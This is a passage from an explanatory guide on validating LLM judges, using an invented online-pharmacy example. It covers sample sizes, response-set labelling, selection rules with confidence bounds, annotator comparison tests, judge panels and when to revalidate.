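and a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The better of the two left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and 87% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. The DeepSeek figure exaggerates the problem, because the team couldn't extract a readable score from roughly 13% to 17% of its judgments and recorded those as "no preference". All four judges are also old. A team can run the same check on a current judge, and if the criteria explain little of the overall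 verdict, it shouldn't use them to explain that verdict to anyone.

### Asking about one criterion at a time

Research on human examiners has found a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every specific score. One remedy is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed.

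In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 school essays and measured the halo effect, which is how closely a judge's sub-scores move together after allowing for the quality of the essay. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was worse in the judges than in trained human raters, although an earlier, less well-matched comparison had suggested it was.

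Reducing the halo effect doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Mikhailov and colleagues moved from one joint call to separate calls, the judges' average agreement with people fell by 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, agreement fell by 3.0 points. In Feuer and colleagues' study, separate calls changed the scores a lot but left the models in largely the same order.

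Separate calls are easy to try, but a team still needs test items on which the criteria conflict. For the pharmacy, one such item could pair a friendly answer with the wrong dose and a curt answer with the right one. A judge that rates the friendly answer as more accurate isn't separating accuracy from tone. Answers that are good or bad on both criteria wouldn't reveal this problem.

### What MRMBench adds

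Separate labels for each quality can also show what a reward model has learned, even though the model returns only one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which tests six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness items come from a dataset made for safety research, and the rest come from a general dataset in which people rated each quality separately.

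A reward model turns a response into a long list of internal numbers, then combines them into its reward. For each dimension, the team trained a small classifier to predict the human label from those numbers, without changing the reward model. If the classifier predicts harmlessness well, the numbers must contain some information about harmlessness.

Huo's team found no reward model that ranked high on all six dimensions. On the harder version of the test, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored higher than Tulu 2 DPO 13B on harmlessness (87.3% to 70.1%) but lower on verbosity (63.0% to 66.6%). Some scores are less informative than they look. On the easier version, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every response the most common label.

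To test whether the scores predict chatbot performance, Huo and colleagues trained ten more reward models, used each one to train a chatbot with PPO, and measured the chatbots on each dimension. The correlation between the reward models' scores and the chatbots' results was above 0.8 for every dimension. That is encouraging, but the ten reward models differed only in their base model and amount of training data. Those trained on more data may have been better on every dimension, in which case the average score would have predicted the results just as well.

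The method also requires access to a model's internals, so it doesn't work for a judge that a team can reach only through a company's interface. It shows what information a reward model holds but not how the model uses that information, so a model that detects verbosity perfectly could still reward verbosity when it should not.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Two careful people can give an answer different labels without either making a mistake. One pharmacist may think "see a doctor if it gets worse" is a sufficient warning, and another may want the answer to list the symptoms. The team should first check whether the written policy settles the disagreement. If it doesn't, the team should keep several labels for the item instead of forcing a single one. With several labels per item, the team can also test whether a judge agrees with the group as closely as a person does.

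Even with more labels, the usual question doesn't capture some of the doubt, because an annotator who must choose "toxic" or "not toxic" can't record that both seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators for a "response set", which is every label that could reasonably apply.

The made-up example below shows why this matters. It gives a group of people's views on one online comment and the results of running two judges on it many times. People in doubt choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one label, whereas Judge 1 chooses "toxic".

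| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses "toxic" if forced | Considers "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge 2's forced-choice answers match people's perfectly, while Judge 1's are off by 30 points. But Judge 1 agrees exactly with people about which labels could reasonably apply to the comment, and differs only in which label it picks when more than one could. If a forum wants to remove any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic, Judge 1 would correctly remove this one and Judge 2 would leave it up.

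Guerdan's team score a judge by comparing, for each label, the share of people who consider it reasonable with the share of the judge's runs that mark it reasonable. They square each difference, add up the squares for each item, and average these sums over all items. In the example, Judge 1 scores 0, which is perfect. Judge 2 scores 0.3² = 0.09, all from "toxic", because it matches people on "not toxic".

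They compared ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. In the published version, which tested nine models, the judge ranked best by forced choice performed up to 31% worse in use than the one chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small was the best judge when they accounted for response sets.

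The 31% is a worst case, and it rests partly on an assumption. The public datasets contained only forced choices, so the team had to model people's response sets. They tried a range of values for the chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, based on what they had measured in the judges (0.10 to 0.53 for fluency). When that chance is low, the choice of method matters less. The study covers only tasks with a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't apply directly to scores from 1 to 100.

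Guerdan and colleagues suggest first removing the ambiguity, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. A team that already has a large set of forced choices doesn't need to start again. In the researchers' tests, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to correct the remaining forced choices, with results almost as good as having response sets for every item.

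### How many items are enough

The number of items depends on the smallest difference the team cares about. When two judges label the same items, only those on which one is right and the other is wrong can separate them. Let d be the share of such items and δ the difference in accuracy. The number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d - δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so two equally good judges would appear to differ 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

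Suppose the pharmacy wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and on 20% of the items one judge is right and the other is wrong. The better judge would then be the right one on 12.5% of all items and the other judge on 7.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.20 - 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 items.

| Items on which only one judge is right | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
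| 10% | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 930 | 230 |

Many public tests are smaller than this. With JudgeBench's 350 pairs and the same 20%, the smallest difference a team could detect with 80% power is about 6.6 points.

The 620 items must all belong to the dimension being tested, so comparing how well two judges detect unsafe answers requires 620 unsafe answers. If only 2% of outputs are unsafe, a team would have to go through 31,000 random outputs to find them, so safety tests usually rely on targeted searches. A small team could also accept a coarser test, since 150 items would still reveal a 10-point gap.

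Items that share a question provide less information than independent ones. If the pharmacy collects four answers to each question, a judge that misunderstands the question may get all four wrong. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between results on the same question. With four answers and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so the requirement rises from 620 items to nearly 1,200. For the same reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends calculating the margins of error by question rather than by individual answer.

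When only two labels are possible, the team can compare two judges by labelling only the items on which they disagree. If both judges give an item the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The team can run both judges on 620 unlabelled items and then label the ones on which they disagree, about 124 here. At 12 minutes per item, this takes about 25 hours, compared with 124 hours for labelling all 620. The comparison shows which judge is better but not how good either one is, so the team still needs a labelled random sample to measure that.

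### Public items and items held back

A judge's training data may include a public benchmark. The judge could then have learned which answers are supposed to win, and its score would overstate how well it will do on new items. Sunkavalli tested for this by giving judges the first 150 words of public essays and checking whether they could continue with the original text. None of the 22 checks detected memorisation. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it.

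Private items from the team's own system largely avoid the problem, but the team can still overfit the judge's prompt to them. Each time someone rewords the prompt and keeps the version with the best score, the prompt fits those particular items a little better. If three prompts are equally good and a judge is right about 80% of the time, picking the highest-scoring one on 620 items would raise the judge's score by up to 1.4 points on average through luck alone.

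The prompt can also change which judge ranks first. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts on 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same judge ranked first with all three prompts in only four combinations. They acknowledge that they chose their final prompts using the same items they reported results on, and that separate items would have been better.

A team should therefore develop its prompts on one part of the data and compare the finished judges on the other. It should split the data by question, so that all answers to the same question stay in the same part. If the team changes a prompt after seeing the final results, it needs new test items for the next comparison, because the old ones have influenced the prompt.

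A small labelled set is also worth keeping to rerun after launch, because the company behind a judge can change the model. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version shifted the average essay score by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest change required about 100 essays.

### The limits of made-up errors

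When a team has to create errors, the simplest method is to change one detail in a good answer. But a judge comparing the two versions can then look for the difference without assessing either answer as a whole.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this in conversations about reference documents. A model writes the good and bad conversations separately, but both put the assistant in the same situation. In a test for invented answers, for example, the user in each conversation asks something the document doesn't cover. One assistant admits it doesn't know, and the other makes something up. A second model then checks that the planned flaw appears in the right place and that the documents support everything else. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw, so it rarely gets credit by guessing.

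Automatic checks still miss some bad items. When people reviewed the *RankJudge* items, the wrong labels were concentrated among the pairs that were hardest for the judges. Tang and colleagues therefore remove the very hardest pairs. This is practical for a large generated set, but it may also remove good, difficult items. A team with a few hundred items could instead have an expert review the ones that every judge gets wrong.

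Creating errors can also leave clues unrelated to the errors themselves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a simple predictor that uses only surface features of the responses, such as length. It reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter response was right on 59.7% of pairs, because an attempt to stop judges from scoring well by picking longer answers overcorrected. Such clues may reflect real preferences in MT-Bench's human votes, one of the five datasets, but a judge shouldn't be able to score well on a test of correctness by measuring length.

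A team can run a similar check on its own items before using them. If a rule based on length or formatting predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the team should add pairs in which that rule gives the wrong answer.

Like the RAND tool's tests, a team's own set of edited answers needs both harmless edits and edits that should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They changed claims such as "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins", and had human annotators confirm which claims had become too strong. They also made edits that changed only the wording. Each judge was set so that at least 90% of its verdicts survived these harmless edits, so the judges would have looked excellent on a test with harmless edits alone. But only about 32% of verdicts changed when they should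 have. That figure is low partly because a judge that must rarely change its verdict will also miss some real changes.

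## Setting requirements and choosing a judge

Usually no candidate judge scores best on every test. Suppose the online pharmacy has cut its shortlist to three judges, with the invented scores below. The style test uses pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or more polished.

| Test | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's preferences | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
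| Harmful answers detected | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Harmless answers passed | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.784 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Worst score | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

### Four selection rules

If the pharmacy chooses the judge with the highest score on the preference benchmark, it gets judge A, which is wrong on nearly a third of the correctness items. Choosing by one benchmark is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, or when mistakes do little harm and the benchmark resembles the task, as when a judge suggests which of two slogans to show first.

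C narrowly has the highest plain average. If the pharmacy raised the weight of harm detection from 20% to 24% and split the rest equally among the other tests, B would come first. A weighted average makes sense when a gain on one test can make up for a loss on another, and the weights should then reflect how serious each error is. In 10,000 answers, of which 2% are harmful, B misses 12 harmful answers and wrongly blocks 784 harmless ones, while C misses 42 and wrongly blocks 196. C therefore avoids 588 needless reviews but lets through 30 more harmful answers, or about one for every 20 reviews avoided. If a review takes five minutes, choosing C on these grounds means treating a missed harmful answer as less serious than the loss of about 100 minutes of a pharmacist's time.

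A third rule is to choose the judge whose lowest score is highest. This also selects C, by 0.79 to 0.78, but C's lowest score is for harm detection and B's is for resisting style, so the two aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.78 on a deliberately hard test may be better than 0.79 on an easy one. The rule fits best when the judge will supply a training reward, because the trained model can exploit a weakness in any category, but even then the scores need to be on a common scale.

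The fourth rule sets minimum requirements and then ranks the judges that meet them on whatever matters most. The pharmacy requires 0.80 for correctness and 0.90 for harm detection. A fails the first and C fails the second, which leaves B. If the pharmacy had required only 0.75 for harm detection, B and C would both have passed, and the pharmacy would have chosen C for its higher correctness score.

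Minimum requirements suit any use in which some failures are too serious for other strengths to make up for. They can also rule out every candidate, which the other three rules never do. If the pharmacy required at least 0.95 for harm detection, all three judges would fail, and pharmacists would have to keep checking the answers until a better judge or prompt passed. Another option is to have B check safety and C check correctness, but that doubles the number of calls, and the two judges' false alarms add up.

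### When a score only just passes

B's 0.94 for harm detection is an estimate from a limited number of items, so its true rate could be below 0.90. A common way to allow for this is the Wilson interval, which works better than adding and subtracting two standard errors when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For a measured rate p on n items, its lower end is

lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) - z × sqrt(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

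where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If B caught 188 of 200 harmful answers, the lower bound is 0.898, just under the requirement. If it caught 282 of 300, which is the same rate, the lower bound is 0.907 and B passes. B's correctness score of 0.85 behaves in the same way, with a lower bound of 0.794 on 200 items and 0.805 on 300.

The other two judges clearly fail even with 200 items per test, because the upper ends of their intervals (0.74 for A's correctness and 0.84 for C's harm detection) are below the requirements. A test can therefore end in a pass, a fail or an undecided result. An undecided result calls for labeling more items rather than lowering the requirement.

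The pharmacy should also decide on its method before it sees any scores. On the 200 items, B would have met the requirement with one more catch, or with a one-sided 95% bound, which uses a z of 1.645 and gives 0.906. One-sided and two-sided bounds are both legitimate, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the scores can pass almost any borderline judge.

Requiring the lower bound to exceed the minimum is strict. A judge whose true detection rate is 94% would pass a test with 300 harmful answers only about 64% of the time. To give that judge an 80% chance of passing, the pharmacy would need about 390 harmful answers. If the pharmacy can't find that many, it could accept a higher risk of approving a judge that is slightly too weak, as long as it does so knowingly.

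### Comparing a judge with human annotators

A fixed minimum is hard to justify when experts disagree about the labels, because nobody knows what score is achievable. A team can instead check whether the judge does about as well as a person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a statistical procedure for this, known as the alt-test. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items. The team then takes these steps:

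1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that person's label agrees with the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the judge's label agrees with them.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
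4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the judge beats that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three pharmacists label 100 answers, and the team leaves out the first to compare her with the judge. On 70 answers, she and the judge agree equally well with the other two pharmacists. The judge agrees better on 12 and she agrees better on 18. The judge therefore does at least as well as she does on a share of 0.82, and she does at least as well as the judge on 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.68, and it does so significantly (t = 2.56). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.78, and its lead of 0.04 is not significant (t = 0.73).

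The judge can therefore count as beating an annotator who did better than it most of the time. The suggested allowance is also largest for experts, whose labels people trust most. That is sensible if the aim is to save expensive labour, but a pharmacy has good reason to use a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes as one factor to consider.

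They tried the test on six models, all now out of date, and ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with features involving shape, such as asymmetry. A team should therefore run the test separately for each dimension.

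The test can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In SummEval, annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on consistency because it gave the top score about as often, although its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. This flaw would be dangerous in a safety test. If three pharmacists agree that 98 of 100 answers are safe and two are not, a judge that always answers "safe" ties on 98 items and loses on two. Its share is 0.98, well above the 0.80 it has to beat, so it passes despite missing both unsafe answers. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. Setting a minimum detection rate, measured on harmful answers alone, also solves the problem.

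*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the test shows that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.56.

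The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of up to five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

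Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the annotators. Pooling annotators can also hide differences between groups. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed against each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even a judge that labels at random can pass when agreement is very low.

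### Two published checklists

Some researchers and companies have published shorter lists of checks. Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before a team uses a judge, which they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or the similar Krippendorff's alpha, alongside exact match, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
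3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs, at temperature 0 and without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is cheap because a team can run all of it on public data, and it would expose a judge that is consistent but biased, like Qwen 3 8B. But it has no safety test, so a team could complete it with MT-Bench and JudgeBench without learning how often the judge misses harmful answers. It also doesn't require any items from the judge's intended use, or any check on best-of-N selection or ranking.

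Its only numerical limit is in the fifth step, and just two of the 21 judges in Norman's data fail it, with a position bias above 0.10. Llama 3.3 70B passes with a reliability of 0.954 and a bias of 0.057, although its kappa on JudgeBench is only 0.283. The limit should also apply to every judge, however repeatable its verdicts are, because low repeatability doesn't make bias more acceptable.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Under this guidance, a team first has the judge score the same output several times, and treats large swings in the scores as a sign that the instructions are too vague. The team then compares the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are good. Finally, the team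 uses a separate judge for each criterion and has at least two different models check the same output.

Both lists include repeated runs and a correction for chance. Google's adds a comparison with experts, which can include a team's own items, and the use of more than one model. The guidance warns about position bias, but the three parts Lagonsin lists don't include swapping the order of the answers or using a second benchmark. As he describes it, Google's list, like Norman's, sets no minimum rate for detecting harmful answers. A team could use either list as a first screen, then add its own safety test and a test of the intended use.

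Google also suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice without immediate human review that its evaluations are getting worse. This works only for errors that the models don't share.

### Cost, thresholds and overfitting

At the rates that Mikhailov and colleagues paid, labelling two validation tests of 300 items each would cost $3,000. That is a lot for a small team whose judge sorts a few hundred drafts, and such a team could reasonably test only the dimension on which a failure would hurt most.

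Validating a heavily used judge can pay for itself by showing that a cheaper model is good enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. With a combination of these methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the reference labels 71.0% of the time and cost about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same methods reached 69.5% and cost about $0.015. The difference in agreement may be due to chance. At those prices, a $3,000 validation that let a team choose the cheaper judge would pay for itself after about 214,000 evaluations.

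A team can also use two judges. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* suggests a fast, cheap model for daily checks and a more powerful one for the final tests before a release. The cheap judge still needs its own validation, because the errors it misses will otherwise go unnoticed until the release or later.

A minimum such as 0.90 is less arbitrary if the team derives it from the harm it is willing to accept. If 200 of the pharmacy's 10,000 monthly answers are harmful, a judge with a detection rate of 0.90 misses 20 of them. The pharmacy can decide whether 20 is tolerable, given any other safeguards, and set the minimum accordingly. If its traffic doubles, a judge with the same detection rate misses 40, so the pharmacy may need to raise the minimum.

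The team should then check whether a slightly different minimum would change the choice. In the invented example, B is the only judge that qualifies for any correctness minimum from 0.69 to 0.85 and any detection minimum from 0.80 to 0.94, so the pharmacy can be confident in the choice even if 0.80 and 0.90 are not exactly right. If moving a minimum by 0.01 changed the winner, the team would need more items or a better reason for that minimum.

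When a team tests many judges on one suite, some will also pass by luck. Suppose ten judges each have a true detection rate of 0.88, and the team accepts any that scores at least 0.90 on 300 items. Each has about a 16% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be over 80%. Requiring the Wilson lower bound to reach 0.90 cuts that chance to under 1%. This stricter rule doesn't help if someone has tuned the judge's prompt on the same items, so the final comparison needs held-out items.

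One well-matched test is sometimes enough. If a judge's only job is to pick the best of several maths solutions, a large set of solutions from the model it will judge, with known answers, tests almost everything that matters. A single test is much less likely to be enough when rare errors do the most damage. A representative sample of the pharmacy's answers would match the task, but harmful answers are so rare that missing them would barely lower a single accuracy score.

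### Panels of judges

A panel asks several judges for a verdict and combines the results. Panels help most when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of harmful answers. The table shows what share the panel misses if the judges' errors are independent, and what share it misses if half of each judge's misses are on answers that all three miss.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, half the errors shared |
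|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Block if at least two judges flag the answer | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Block if any judge flags the answer | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When the judges share errors, no voting rule can lower the miss rate below the 5% that all three miss. Blocking an answer when any judge flags it also causes more false alarms. If each judge independently flags 8% of harmless answers, the panel blocks 22% of them.

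There is some good evidence for panels. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that averaging scores from different providers' models consistently beat running one model several times. Averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. But some models, especially Anthropic's, judged very similarly, so adding another from the same family may contribute little. Calderon and colleagues tested older models and found less benefit. Combining several models and prompts did no better than giving a single model a few worked examples.

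A panel's performance depends on which models are in it as well as how many. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had open models write database queries for 82 requests and ran each query on ten databases to check whether it was correct. They then took the six best models and tested every possible panel of one to six members, accepting a query only if every member called it correct. They required unanimity partly because a majority vote can amplify a bias that the members share. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries than single judges and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were in the panel.

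Their worry about majority votes is justified when most judges make the same kind of mistake. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a centre for AI in education at the National University of Singapore, describes how 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A majority vote makes such judges even worse at rejecting incorrect feedback. If three judges each accept 75% of it, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will accept it 84% of the time.

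AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a few human labels reduced error more than a large panel of judges did. The team used only five human-labelled datasets to estimate how often each judge accepted good and bad feedback, then corrected the results for those biases. The maximum error fell to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model panel.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. High correlation is a useful warning of shared errors, but two accurate judges will also agree often because both are right. A team with labelled items can measure how often judges are wrong on the same items and choose the judges whose errors overlap least.

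Panels that discuss their verdicts over several rounds are expensive to run. To avoid this cost, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out a discussion between several evaluators and then give a verdict. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, against 65.8% for Skywork-Critic 70B, a larger specialised judge. The result doesn't show that a simulated panel avoids shared errors, since one model writes every speaker's part. The team also trained the model only on discussions that had reached the human-labelled answer, so some of the improvement may come from those labels.

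The team should therefore test a panel with the same validation suite as a single judge, using the voting rule it will use in practice. If the three pharmacy judges voted by majority, for example, the panel's detection rate would depend on which harmful answers A, B and C each miss, and the team can't work that out from their separate scores.

### When to validate again

A pass applies to one model with one prompt, one policy and one kind of output. If any of these changes, the team needs to repeat at least part of the suite:

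| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The judge model or its version | The whole suite |
| The prompt, scoring scale or reasoning setting | The whole suite, using new items for the final comparison |
| The policy | Safety, after relabelling every item that the new policy affects |
| The outputs, such as a new chatbot, language or subject | Correctness, safety and fitness for use, on a sample of the new outputs |
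| One member of a panel | The whole panel |

Changing the prompt can have a large effect. In Soumik's study, adding the combined methods for reducing bias raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. A careless change could lower agreement just as much. A change in the outputs being judged is easier to overlook, because the judge stays the same. If the pharmacy replaced its chatbot with a stronger model, the remaining errors might be subtler, and B's detection rate of 0.94 on the old chatbot's mistakes might no longer apply.

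As Norman and colleagues warn, a company can also update a hosted model without announcing it. To catch this, each week a team can rerun the items it has kept for this purpose and count the verdicts that change. If a judge normally changes 3% of its verdicts on a rerun, it would change about nine out of 300, and rarely more than 15 by chance. If 20 verdicts changed in one week, the team should assume the model is different and run the full suite again.
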